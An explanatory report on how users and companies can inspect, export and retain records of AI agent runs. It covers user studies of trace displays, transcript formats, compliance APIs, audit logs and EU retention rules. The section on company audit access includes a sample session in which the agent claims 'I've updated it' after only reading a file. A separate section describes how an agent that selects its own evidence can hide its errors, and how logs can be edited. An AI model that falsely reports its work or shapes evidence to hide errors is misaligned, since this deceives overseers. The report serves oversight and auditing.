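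Twenty people who used agents at least weekly reviewed recorded runs in 46 sessions. In every session they had the prompt, the final output and a progress checklist modelled on Claude Cowork's, and in half of them they also had the graph. They correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

| Task | What went wrong | Correct without the graph | Correct with the graph |
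|---|---|---|---|
| Screen job applicants | The agent accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | The prompt swapped the articles meant for Slack with those meant for a spreadsheet | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List books by genre | The prompt left out the separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews | The agent added old reviews again | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

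The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. In the book task, one participant saw two branches leading to two sheets and realised that "there should be a third branch." In the applicant task, the agent had taken the right steps but misjudged a fact, so the graph looked normal. The Lisbon error would be just as easy to miss unless the user opened the box for setting the dates.

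People did best when they compared sources, for example by reading the prompt against the output. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions where they did this, 1 of the 10 where they looked only at the output, and neither of the 2 where they looked only at the graph. This may be because more careful people were more likely to compare sources. One participant, who had accepted the wrong result for the job applicants, likened the result to a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry."

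The overall difference is statistically significant but imprecise. In Wu and colleagues' model, the odds of a correct judgement could be anywhere from about twice to about a hundred times as high. Every run contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect score, and the study can't show whether the graph would lead people to reject good work. The researchers had also refined Trace2Flow on the same tasks, so its graphs of runs on other tasks may be less accurate.

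### Why the gains differ so much

Trace2Flow's result looks much better than HANSEL's, or than that of the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, where the new interface didn't help people catch more errors. The main reason is probably that Trace2Flow's comparison group could see less. People without the Trace2Flow graph had a checklist and the output but couldn't inspect the inputs and results of each step. In the other two studies, everyone had the full trace and could also use a browser.

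These results are compatible. People seem to catch more errors when they get a record they can inspect instead of a checklist. When they already have the full record, a display that selects parts of it may save time without helping them catch many more errors. Wu and colleagues didn't compare the graph with a full log of the same run, so much of its benefit may come from access to the steps rather than from seeing them as a graph.

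The kinds of error also differed. Two of the four Trace2Flow errors were mistakes in the prompt, which the agent followed. A user can find such a mistake by comparing the graph with the original assignment, without knowing anything about the websites or files involved. Judging whether an aquarium ticket price is right, however, requires outside information.

### One formula instead of 500 cells

Selecting evidence can also mean choosing the right unit to display. When an agent changes a spreadsheet, a literal diff would list every changed cell, even if one formula produced them all. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, an add-in for Microsoft Excel that shows the formula instead. If a formula that looks up prices fills 500 cells, the user sees that formula, the cells it reads from and the cells it writes to.

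An early version highlighted every affected cell, which people found overwhelming. They could click a cell to see its formula, but this was impractical for a large range. Checking one formula is quicker and can catch an error that affects all 500 results, though the user may still need to look at a few cells for odd cases, such as a missing price.

Pista also pauses after each change to the data or calculations, and after each decision that affects later steps. It groups smaller operations so that it doesn't pause constantly. The user can ask about the step or correct it before Pista continues. If a correction affects later steps, Pista creates a new version of those steps and keeps the old version for comparison.

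Sixteen people did one task with Pista and another with an agent that changed the spreadsheet directly and then wrote a summary. They completed about the same share of the requirements with each, 53% with Pista and 50% with the other agent. They noticed slightly more problems per session with Pista, 2.12 compared with 1.75 (including problems the tool pointed out). The clearest gain was in their understanding of the agent's work. When asked what it had done and why, they gave an average of 4.4 relevant details after using Pista and 2.9 after using the other agent.

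Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in the agent's decisions, and that better displays for reviewing finished work aren't enough. Several participants said Pista helped them notice problems they would otherwise have missed. But the comparison agent lacked Pista's formula display and explanations as well as its pauses. To test the conclusion, the researchers would have needed a third group that saw the same formulas and explanations after the run.

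Working step by step also takes attention, and it doesn't guarantee careful checking. One participant trusted Pista more and therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Only 6 of the 16 participants used the display of formulas and affected cells, so the better explanations may have come more from the pauses or the text beside each step.

### Permissions and lasting changes

A display that selects only the evidence for an answer can leave out something the user needs to know. Suppose an agent finds the cheapest hotel but also creates an account on a booking site. A tool like HANSEL might reasonably drop that step, since the account isn't evidence that the hotel is the cheapest, but the user would still want to know about it.

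Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, address this problem with AgentTrace, a design for reviewing agents that operate a user's computer. They based it on interviews about OpenClaw, a personal agent that people extend with add-ons called skills. The people they interviewed often knew that such agents were risky, but had trouble explaining what a skill could do or what might remain after they uninstalled the agent. AgentTrace shows five kinds of information:

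| Information | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task timeline | The agent's actions in order | It inspected a project, then installed software |
| Resources touched | Files, websites, passwords and programs the agent used | It edited a file outside the project folder |
| Permission history | The tool, account and approval behind each action | It ran a command on the user's own computer without asking |
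| Provenance | What led to each action | A skill's setup instructions called for a download |
| Lasting changes | What remains after the task | A scheduled task or a program still running in the background |

The permission history helps the user distinguish an action they approved from one that a broad setting allowed. The list of lasting changes shows them what they may need to undo. Neither is easy to find in an ordinary trace, where a scheduled task might appear as one command among dozens.

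Twelve people reviewed three invented cases, including one in which an agent got a Python program running but also changed the user's command-line settings. They answered 85% of factual questions correctly with AgentTrace, compared with 61% with a chat-style summary and a simplified log. With AgentTrace, they also found more of the risky actions that the researchers had planted (an average of 3.8, compared with 2.1, on a scale of 0 to 5) and wrote better plans for cleaning up afterwards (3.4 out of 4, compared with 1.6). These plans named specific files and programs to inspect, while those written with the summary and log were often vague, such as "I would uninstall it".

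These gains are large, but the comparison was again with a display that showed much less. If the simplified log left out some of the changes, even a careful reader could not have found them there. Each person also reviewed every case with both displays and could have remembered details from the first time, though Peng and Li varied the order to limit this effect.

AgentTrace is also a mock-up. A working version would have to detect changes to files, settings and installed software. A log of tool calls can miss changes made by a script, so the product would need to compare the computer before and after the run, or monitor it throughout.

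### Screenshots and recordings as proof of work

Some companies already show users selected material instead of the log. When Google (2025) introduced its coding platform Antigravity, it advised users to "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". An artifact is something the agent produces for the user to review, such as a plan, a task list, a screenshot or a browser recording. Google argued that scrolling through tool calls is tedious and that artifacts let users check the agent's logic "at a glance".

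In Google's tutorial *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the user asks for a simple to-do list web app. The agent first produces a plan, which the user can comment on, and then a task list. After it writes the code, the user can review the diffs. The agent then starts the app and tests it, for instance by adding and updating tasks. It finishes with a "walkthrough", a file explaining what it did to check the app. The file may include a screenshot or a recording of the test. Another Google tutorial describes a walkthrough that also lists the completed features and the results of the checks.

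Users can also comment on the images. If a user writes "Change the blue theme to orange theme" on a screenshot, the agent makes the change, tests the app again and updates the walkthrough. This makes an artifact more useful than a log entry for someone who knows how the app should look but can't read its code.

Artifacts differ in how much they prove. A recording shows what appeared in the browser, so it's good evidence that adding a task worked at least once. The walkthrough's text is the agent's own account, like a completion report. The plan and task list mainly show what the agent intended to do. A user who sees them all in one place could easily give them the same weight.

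The agent also decides what to test. If it records itself adding a task but never restarts the app, the recording can't show whether the app saves tasks permanently. The recording also wouldn't show a changed database setting or a deleted file. Google says in its launch post that screenshots and walkthroughs provide "the necessary and sufficient context" for checking changes to an app's appearance, but gives no test results to support this. For a small app, users can get better evidence by opening it and trying the features they care about.

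### When a model chooses the evidence

The main objection to these displays is that a model choosing the evidence can hide its own error. The risk is greatest when the agent selects the evidence for its own work, as in Antigravity. If the agent has misunderstood the request, it will probably test the app against that misunderstanding, and the recording will show the app passing those tests.

HANSEL uses a separate model to select the evidence, which reduces this risk. But that model reads the agent's reasoning and answer, and is instructed to report the path that led to the answer. If the agent saw a page listing a cheaper apartment but later abandoned that search, HANSEL would probably omit the page for that reason, even though it proves the answer wrong.

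The selecting model also makes mistakes. The researchers checked the 532 passages it chose and judged 84% valid. Some of the others contained the model's reasoning and didn't appear on the page. Showing the real page gives users some protection, because they can look for the passage themselves.

Selecting evidence can also reveal when an agent found none for its answer. When asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia, one agent answered from what it had learnt in training. HANSEL would have no evidence page to show, so the user would see an empty display and know to check the answer.

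In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested how much hiding an agent's steps can affect judgements of its work. They had seven language models, rather than people, judge the same recorded runs in full and in shortened form, and counted how often shortening turned a correct judgement into a wrong or unusable one. This happened in 31.0% of cases when one high-level action replaced several smaller ones, 30.9% when the record hid a helper agent's work, and 20.3% when it hid part of the earlier history.

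When one high-level action replaced several, models that judged the run directly lost 16.4% of their correct judgements, nearly all of which became wrong verdicts. Models that first had to identify the supporting evidence lost 34.5%, mostly because they declined to give a verdict, and they gave fewer wrong verdicts. This is safer for users, because being told there is not enough evidence is less risky than being wrongly told that the run succeeded.

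When the models received the hidden steps again, they recovered 85.5% of the lost judgements. In a smaller test with two models and two sets of runs, Sheshanarayana and Goli varied how much they restored:

| What the model received after a failure | Lost judgements recovered |
|---|---|
| The same shortened record again | 23–33% |
| The names of the hidden actions and tools, in order | 34–54% |
| The hidden steps in full | 74–83% |

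Asking the models again recovered up to a third of the lost judgements, so some of the original failures probably came from inconsistent answers rather than missing information. Showing the names of actions helped somewhat, but the models needed the full steps to recover most of their judgements. In the Lisbon example, an action's name would be "Set dates", while the full step would include 15 and 18 May. These results support copying exact values from the tool call into the display and linking each summary to the steps behind it.

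The study's findings may not fully apply to displays such as HANSEL. The study hid steps according to fixed rules, whereas HANSEL uses a model that is meant to keep the relevant ones. People may also respond differently from models. They may give up partway through a restored log that a model can read to the end, and few HANSEL users started with the full trace even though it was available.

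## What an individual user can save, share or export

When an agent's summary leaves out an important step, the user needs the record behind it. How much of that record an individual subscriber can get depends mainly on where the agent ran. Coding agents that run on the user's own computer save nearly everything in files there. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the user can usually keep the conversation, share a link to it or request an account export, but companies rarely document whether these include tool calls.

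### Transcripts on the user's own computer

Claude Code saves each session to a text file in the user's home folder, in JSONL format (one structured entry per line). According to Anthropic, the file records anything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output. *Claude Code Transcript Format*, a set of personal notes, says that every line has a timestamp and that tool results can contain images. The model's reasoning appears only as the encrypted text that McCanna found.

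By default, Claude Code deletes these transcripts after 30 days. Users can choose a different period of at least one day. Willison (2025), who had 379 megabytes of these files, recommended 99,999 days, or about 274 years. Recent versions keep transcripts from Claude Desktop and Cowork sessions indefinitely unless the user sets a limit.

Keeping transcripts for years is risky, because Claude Code doesn't encrypt them. If the agent reads a file of passwords, the passwords stay in the transcript, and only the computer's file permissions protect them. Users can turn transcripts off, or delete one project's transcripts with the command `claude purge`.

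Codex also saves a JSONL file for each session. The file contains timestamped records of prompts, responses, tool calls, approval decisions and token counts, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (2026). The approval decisions could show whether the user agreed to a particular command. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* gives no age limit for local transcripts, but users can turn off local history or cap the size of the history file. If they set a cap, Codex drops the oldest entries to stay within it. Since June 2026, users have been able to archive a session and resume it later, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle*.

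A user can share either kind of file, but the recipient will probably need a viewer or converter to read it comfortably. Independent developers have built several. Deleting the file may not remove every copy, because OpenAI may store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs locally, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*.

### Copilot sessions and VS Code's changing logs

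GitHub itself stores the sessions of Copilot's cloud agent. As of June 2026, users could archive these sessions but not delete them, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. Archiving only removes a session from the user's list. By default, anyone with access to the repository (the shared project) can find its sessions under "All sessions", even those missing from their own list. The page doesn't describe a way to download a session's log.

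Sessions from Copilot's command-line tool and from code editors are private by default, and users can delete them. If a user shares one, colleagues see the prompts, responses and file changes but can't continue the session.

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, keeps more of its agent session records now than it did in mid-2026. In June, Microsoft's *Debugging agent work* warned that the debug log disappeared when the user restarted the editor. The searchable session history kept at most 1,000 characters of each user message and 5,000 of each response, according to *Query session history with chronicle*. By November, the debug panel included past sessions and stored its logs on the user's computer, according to *Debug chat interactions*. The November documentation no longer mentions the character limits, but Microsoft doesn't say that it removed them.

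The debug log is the most complete record VS Code offers, since it shows the input and output of each tool call. Users can export it as an OpenTelemetry file. But they have to turn on an experimental setting before the run, so someone who becomes suspicious only afterwards may have no log to export.

That user can still copy the whole conversation, including what Microsoft's *Save, sync, and query session history* calls "thinking steps" and tool calls. VS Code can also save the prompts and responses as a JSON file, which other programs can read. Uploading session history to GitHub was on by default in June, but by November it was experimental and off by default.

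### Share links and account exports

A ChatGPT share link shows a snapshot of a conversation. On a personal account, anyone with the link can open it, and the user can't set an expiry date, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. The snapshot doesn't include later messages unless the user updates the link. Deleting the link stops access to the snapshot but doesn't remove copies that recipients have continued in their own accounts. In August 2025, Google briefly indexed public ChatGPT links before OpenAI withdrew the feature that caused this, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks*.

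Claude's links also show a snapshot, including any artifacts Claude made. They leave out attached files and the raw data that Claude retrieved through MCP, according to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*. This protects the user's privacy, but a recipient who reads Claude's summary of a Slack discussion cannot check it against the messages.

Manus users can create a public link to a task. Manus' *How can I share a task?* says support staff use these links to investigate faults, so the links presumably show more than the final answer, but the page doesn't list what they include.

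In ChatGPT, research reports follow the same rules as ordinary chats. Someone who saves only the finished report and deletes the chat keeps the text and citations but loses the activity history.

Account exports cover many conversations at once. A ChatGPT export is a ZIP file containing conversations in JSON and a viewer with sections for ChatGPT, Codex and files. It can take up to seven days to arrive, and the link from the settings menu works for 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. The export can't restore deleted chats, and it omits scheduled tasks.

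Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* describes a similar export that leaves out the files the user uploaded. The download link also lasts 24 hours and may work only once. On business plans, the employer controls whether members can export their own data.

In the table, "not stated" means that the documentation doesn't mention the item, so it may still be included.

| What the user can keep or share | Tool calls | Tool results | Screenshots | Reasoning | How long it lasts |
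|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcript | Yes | Yes | Images that tools return | Encrypted | 30 days by default |
| Codex transcript | Yes | Probably, since Codex can resume from it | Not stated | Summary and encrypted text | No age limit given |
| Copilot cloud session | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, according to GitHub | The user can't delete it |
| Conversation copied from VS Code | Yes | Possibly | Not stated | "Thinking steps" | As long as the user keeps it |
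| VS Code debug log | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | No period given |
| ChatGPT share link | Not stated | Not stated | Some images | Not stated | Until the user deletes the link or chat |
| Claude share link | Not stated | Not raw MCP data | Not stated | Not stated | Until the user turns it off |
| Manus public link | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No period given |
| ChatGPT account export | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 24 hours to download |
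| Claude account export | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 24 hours to download |

### When someone else has to trust the record

A transcript that helps its owner find a mistake may not convince a bank or a court, because the owner can edit a plain text file and its timestamps normally come from the owner's computer. Each line of a Claude Code transcript has an identifier and includes the identifier of the line before it. These identifiers don't depend on the content, so in the Lisbon example someone could change "15 May" to "14 May" and the lines would still link up.

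A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. But someone who controls the whole file could recalculate all the later hashes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends checking the chain against signing keys and a saved checkpoint that another party holds. To test whether the log is complete, it recommends comparing it with a record that the agent doesn't write, such as a bank statement. This comparison would still miss an event absent from both records.

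*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate program that signs every agent request that uses the user's credentials. The program logs each action, the agent, the person who authorised it and the outcome. File edits don't need credentials, so they enter the log only as reports from the agent's own software. Someone who controls the computer could stop the program, but this would leave a provable gap in the log.

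Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people should be entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware, and that no existing system provided one. Zhang's prototype uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of log entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole log. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, a user needs one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. A log of 10,000 entries has 14 levels and each hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof is only 448 bytes long. The prototype typically added less than 1.3 milliseconds to each action, so speed isn't a serious obstacle.

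Users can get part of this protection without new software. *Agentic process evidence* proposes storing a hash of each session log alongside the code the agent changed. A user could send a transcript's hash to the other party as soon as a dispute begins. This would show that the transcript hadn't changed since then, but not that it was accurate before.

A log on a company's servers is usually better evidence than a local file because the user can't rewrite it. Users can't delete Copilot sessions, which reduces their privacy but also prevents them from removing an embarrassing run. A ChatGPT link can be less complete because the user can share a single response instead of the whole conversation.

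### A disputed hotel booking

Suppose the user in the Lisbon example asks ChatGPT's cloud browser to book the room as well. It books 15 to 18 May instead of 14 to 17 May, and the user notices after the free cancellation period has ended. The user could produce:

- The chat, with the original request and the user's reply to the confirmation that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT requests before a payment.
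- Any screenshots still in the chat.
- An account export, which may or may not include the tool call that set the dates.
- The hotel's confirmation email and the card statement, which the agent didn't write.
- A signed payment record, if the booking site supports one.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, creates signed payment records called mandates. It has separate mandates for what the customer wanted and what was in the cart, and the seller signs the checkout it offers. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that these signatures don't show that the cart matched the person's request. They also exist only where the seller has adopted the system. Here, a signed cart could prove that the user authorised 15 to 18 May, which would help the hotel more than the user.

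The confirmation in the chat could also hurt the user's case if it gave the wrong dates and the user approved them, because the user had a chance to catch the error. If it gave the right dates, it would support a complaint to OpenAI, but the hotel could still reply that it sold the room the agent ordered.

The most useful missing record is the tool call that set the dates. A local Claude Code or Codex transcript would normally contain it. Programmers can therefore get a fuller record than people whose agents spend their money, even though programmers' mistakes are often reversible. A user in a dispute should keep the chat, save a copy of the booking page before it changes and request the export early.

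### Data-access rights

People in the European Union can also ask for their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) explains that Article 15 entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company is processing, usually for free, along with details such as who receives the data and how long the company plans to keep it. Companies normally have a month to respond. OpenAI accepts requests through its Privacy Portal but doesn't say whether the response includes more than the ordinary export.

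This right probably covers much of a run record, because personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. The user's request, the dates of the booking and a screenshot of the user's account would all normally qualify. *Data Portability Revisited* takes a narrower view, that access covers only metadata and what people enter, not data a company observes or derives. That is hard to reconcile with the European Data Protection Board's 2023 guidelines on the right of access, which include activity logs, search activity and inferences about a person.

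The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2023 that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. Neither the ruling nor the guidelines dealt specifically with AI agents. A company might still argue that parts of a log aren't about the user, or that releasing the model's hidden reasoning would expose trade secrets. The separate right to data portability in Article 20 is narrower because it covers only data the person provided.

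An agent's work may also involve several companies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that these companies have no shared way to combine their records in response to an access request. The user in Lisbon might have to ask OpenAI, the booking site and the hotel separately, then match the replies by time.

The EU's AI Act helps this user less. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, but it doesn't define what an agent's session log must contain. This duty doesn't give users a general right to receive the logs, and an ordinary hotel-booking agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

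## Company audit access and how long records are kept

A company may need to find out what an employee's agent did months earlier, perhaps because a customer has complained or a regulator has asked. Employees' files and chats are a poor starting point because they are spread over many laptops and accounts, so AI companies offer business customers central records. The fullest records are usually reserved for enterprise plans.

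### Audit logs, compliance APIs and OpenTelemetry

Each entry in an audit log records an event, such as an employee signing in or uploading a file, and typically gives the time, account, type of event and network address. Anthropic lets owners of Enterprise accounts download a log of the past 180 days. The log identifies chats by number and leaves out what people wrote in them.

A compliance API gives the customer's own software access to content such as prompts, answers and files. Lawyers use it to gather evidence, and security teams use it to look for leaked data.

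With OpenTelemetry, the agent's software sends events to a monitoring system that the customer runs, and the customer decides how long to keep the events. Depending on the settings, they may contain the text of prompts and tool calls or only facts about them, such as how long a call took.

Product names blur these distinctions. Anthropic's Compliance API includes an audit log, called the "activity feed", and separate access to chats and agent sessions. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, some customers who only build software on Claude can get the feed but none of the content. A company with the Compliance API may therefore be unable to read any prompts.

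### One session in each record

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* includes a short sample session. At 14:02:11 on 9 July 2026, an employee asks Cowork to fix a failing test. Claude reads the test file. In its next message, 27 seconds after the request, Claude says that the test was checking an out-of-date expiry time and adds, "I've updated it."

| Record | What an auditor could learn | What would be missing |
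|---|---|---|
| Audit log export | Probably that the employee had signed in | The session, since the published list of events has none for Cowork |
| OpenTelemetry, default settings | Someone sent a prompt; one file-reading call succeeded; whether a person approved it; the model, cost and connected folders | The request, the reply and the name of the file |
| OpenTelemetry with content turned on | The request, the reply and the file's path as well | The text that Claude read |
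| Compliance API transcript | The request, the reply, the tool call and the text it returned | Who approved the call, what it cost and the model's reasoning |

The sample contains a call that reads the file but none that changes it, so nothing in it supports "I've updated it." Anthropic presumably shortened the sample for its manual, but an auditor could catch a real false report the same way. The default telemetry would also show that Claude had only read a file, but without the reply, the auditor wouldn't know that Claude had claimed to edit anything.

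Telemetry mainly adds a record of approvals. Anthropic records whether a Claude Code user allowed a call once, allowed it permanently, refused it or dismissed the prompt. If the software decided without asking, the event is usually labeled only "config", which covers company policy, the user's own rules and several other causes. A recorded "Yes" doesn't show that the user read the command, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts approved a dangerous command.

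A company that wants both the content and the approvals has to combine the two records, which it can do because Anthropic uses the same user identifiers in both. In Cowork's telemetry, Anthropic also gives all events that follow from one prompt a shared identifier, so an auditor can separate one request from the next.

The transcript suits coding agents best, because most of what they read and write is text. It omits images, so an auditor reviewing a browser agent sees "[image content not shown]" where each screenshot was. In the Lisbon example, the transcript would contain 15 and 18 May if the agent had typed the dates, but might contain only the position of each click if the agent had selected them on a calendar. For research done on users' machines, the transcript includes the search queries but omits web search results and the citations attached to the answer.

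Anthropic builds these transcripts from the requests that reach its servers, so they can miss changes a script made on the user's computer. An auditor would need the computer's own records to find those changes.

Anthropic also labels entries that are less certain than others. One label marks earlier assistant messages that the user's software supplied and that Anthropic couldn't match to a response it had captured. Another marks missing content as "not captured", which Anthropic says doesn't prove that no record exists. A third shows where the software rewrote the conversation, for example during compaction.

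### The gap in Cowork's records

Anthropic launched Cowork as a research preview for individual subscribers on 12 January 2026. When the preview reached Team and Enterprise plans, it was on by default, but owners could turn it off.

According to a copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* archived on 27 March, Cowork activity didn't appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. Anthropic told companies that needed an audit trail, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads." Cowork stored its history on each user's computer, where administrators couldn't manage or export it centrally. They could collect OpenTelemetry events, but Anthropic warned that these didn't replace audit logging.

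The product then spread faster than its records, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* and the separate *Claude Platform release notes*:

- On 9 April, Cowork became generally available on Mac and Windows. Enterprise administrators could now turn it on for some teams and not others.
- On 7 July, Anthropic began bringing it to the web and phones, with sessions that ran in Anthropic's cloud.
- On 3 August, the Compliance API began returning transcripts of those cloud sessions, in beta.
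- On 11 August, it began returning transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' own machines, also in beta.
- On 26 August, coverage of both products left beta.

Companies could therefore use the finished desktop product for four months before they could retrieve its transcripts through the API. Anthropic had disclosed the problem, and a bank that followed the March warning would have avoided it. But Cowork was on by default, so a company could have run into the problem without reading the warning.

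Under the new coverage, Anthropic captures sessions on users' machines only while the company has the Compliance API turned on, and it doesn't list sessions that ended before capture began. An auditor investigating a Cowork task from April 2026 would have to rely on any telemetry the company had collected, or on the employee's computer if the employee still had it.

The transcripts now include prompts, replies, tool calls and results. By default, Anthropic cuts each tool input and each piece of returned text at 10,000 bytes, but a customer can ask for up to about a megabyte. Anthropic has since added Claude's Microsoft 365 add-ins and, still in beta, Claude in Chrome and the Google add-ins.

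Several kinds of work remain outside, according to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*:

- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud.
- Claude Code used with a developer's API key, or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services.
- Sessions on users' machines under an agreement that Anthropic will retain no data.
- Anything on the user's computer that the software never sent to Anthropic.

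The first exclusion is awkward because cloud sessions are the ones Claude Code links to from commits by default, so a reviewer may be able to follow a link to a session that the compliance department can't retrieve. Companies on the Team plan also can't get transcripts through the API, although the March warning also addressed them. They can still use OpenTelemetry.

Telemetry also has gaps. A developer can turn off part of Claude Code's export unless an administrator locks the setting. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says that Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone send no prompt text, even if the company has chosen to include content.

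### OpenAI, GitHub and Microsoft

OpenAI has offered a compliance API for ChatGPT Enterprise since July 2024. In December 2025 it became part of the Compliance Logs Platform, which supplies records as files that nobody can change after OpenAI writes them. An update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) promises records within minutes and lists new logs for administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex usage. The announcement doesn't say whether the Codex log contains commands and their results or only counts of use.

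In March 2026, OpenAI added a log of conversations and scheduled the June removal of the older way to retrieve them. The platform keeps logs for 30 days, so a customer that needs them for longer has to download them continuously.

GitHub's ordinary audit log covers the past 180 days. It can show that Copilot opened a pull request, who started the work and which session it came from, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*. The log doesn't include prompts that people send from their own computers. GitHub notes that some companies wrote their own software to collect those prompts.

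On 2 July 2026, GitHub began giving companies access to records of prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot's cloud agent, its command-line tool and the main code editors. The service is in preview and requires GitHub Enterprise Cloud with company-managed accounts. A customer can have GitHub stream the data to its own system, or use a program to request the last 48 hours of data through a REST API.

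If a run ends at 4 pm on Friday and a manager hears about it at 9 am on Monday, 65 hours have passed, and the company can no longer retrieve the session through the REST API. The API is useful for checking something that has just happened, but a company that wants an archive has to set up the stream beforehand.

GitHub limits each streamed record to 1 megabyte, cutting larger ones to fit and marking them as truncated. Long runs are probably the most likely to exceed the limit, because an agent normally sends the whole conversation with every call to the model.

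GitHub can stream Copilot sessions to Purview, Microsoft's suite for compliance and data protection. Purview also keeps audit records for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. These records show who used Copilot, when, in which app and which files it drew on, but not the text of the conversation. Microsoft stores that text separately, and investigators can find it with Purview's legal search tools. A company that uses both kinds of Copilot may therefore have full GitHub sessions in Purview alongside Microsoft 365 audit records that leave out the conversation text.

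| Record | Coverage | Plan | How far back | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic audit log export | Sign-ins, settings, chat and file events | Enterprise | 180 days | Anthropic emails a link; no time given |
| Anthropic activity feed | The same sort of events, without chat text | Enterprise and eligible developer accounts | 6 years | Up to 1 minute |
| Anthropic transcripts, users' machines | Prompts, replies, tool calls and results | Enterprise | 6 years by default | Usually minutes |
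| Anthropic transcripts, cloud Cowork | The same | Enterprise | No default limit | Not stated |
| Cowork OpenTelemetry | Events, with content if turned on | Team or Enterprise | Customer decides | Sent as events occur |
| OpenAI Compliance Logs Platform | Conversations, sign-ins, administrators' actions, Codex usage | Enterprise or Edu | 30 days | Minutes |
| GitHub audit log | Agents' actions on GitHub | Copilot Business or Enterprise | 180 days | Not stated |
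| GitHub session stream | Prompts, responses and tool calls | Enterprise Cloud with managed accounts | Customer decides | Streamed automatically |
| GitHub REST API | The same | The same | 48 hours | On request |
| Microsoft Purview audit, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Events and files used, without text | Microsoft 365 business plans | 180 days as standard | No guaranteed time |

### How records expire

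Suppose an employee asks an agent on 1 November to book the room in Lisbon, and finds out that the dates are wrong only on arrival on 14 May, 194 days later. The booking would be gone from every record in the table with a limit of 180 days or less. An Anthropic transcript from the employee's own machine would normally still exist.

If the company sets its own retention period for conversations, that period replaces the six-year default for these transcripts. For organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law, the maximum is 30 days, even though hospitals and insurers may well need to investigate something older.

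Anthropic applies the retention period to each call to the model, not to the whole session, so the earliest messages in a long session expire first, including the user's original request. An auditor could have a record of what the agent did last week but not of what the user had asked it to do.

Companies can copy records to their own archive, but a program that requests only sessions active since it last ran can permanently miss one whose final call Anthropic was still processing. Anthropic advises overlapping the time periods and removing duplicates. It also suggests storing a hash of every record so that the company can later show that nobody has changed its copy. The activity feed doesn't include a total count, so the company needs its own notes to show that an export was complete.

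Finance firms have a particular reason to build archives because US rules require broker-dealers to keep business communications for at least three years, far longer than OpenAI's 30 days. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists outside services, such as Global Relay and Hadrius, that store Claude conversations to meet these rules.

### What the EU AI Act requires

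Three articles of the EU's AI Act cover logs, and they apply only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems intended for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent intended to screen job applicants would probably count as high-risk, and a company that turns a general agent into a recruitment tool can take on the duties of a provider.

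Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after release. The article specifies what the records must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database.

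Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 19 requires the same of the provider. Six months is always more than 180 days, so the common 180-day log would fall slightly short if it were the only copy. A company using the services that keep logs for 30 days or 48 hours would have to keep its own copies.

These duties were originally to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, moves the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. On that timetable, the duties don't apply yet.

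### Employees and the employer's copy

Auditors want records kept for a long time because complaints and lawsuits can take years to appear. But under the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, a company should collect no more personal data than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. An employer could justify keeping trading records for years, but would find it harder to justify keeping six years of every employee's agent sessions just in case.

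These sessions can contain private material. An employee may ask for help with a letter to their doctor, or an agent may open a folder of payslips while looking for something else. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in the transcripts. Since October 2026, its Compliance API has also returned each employee's standing instructions for Claude, where someone might have explained that they have dyslexia or find long messages difficult.

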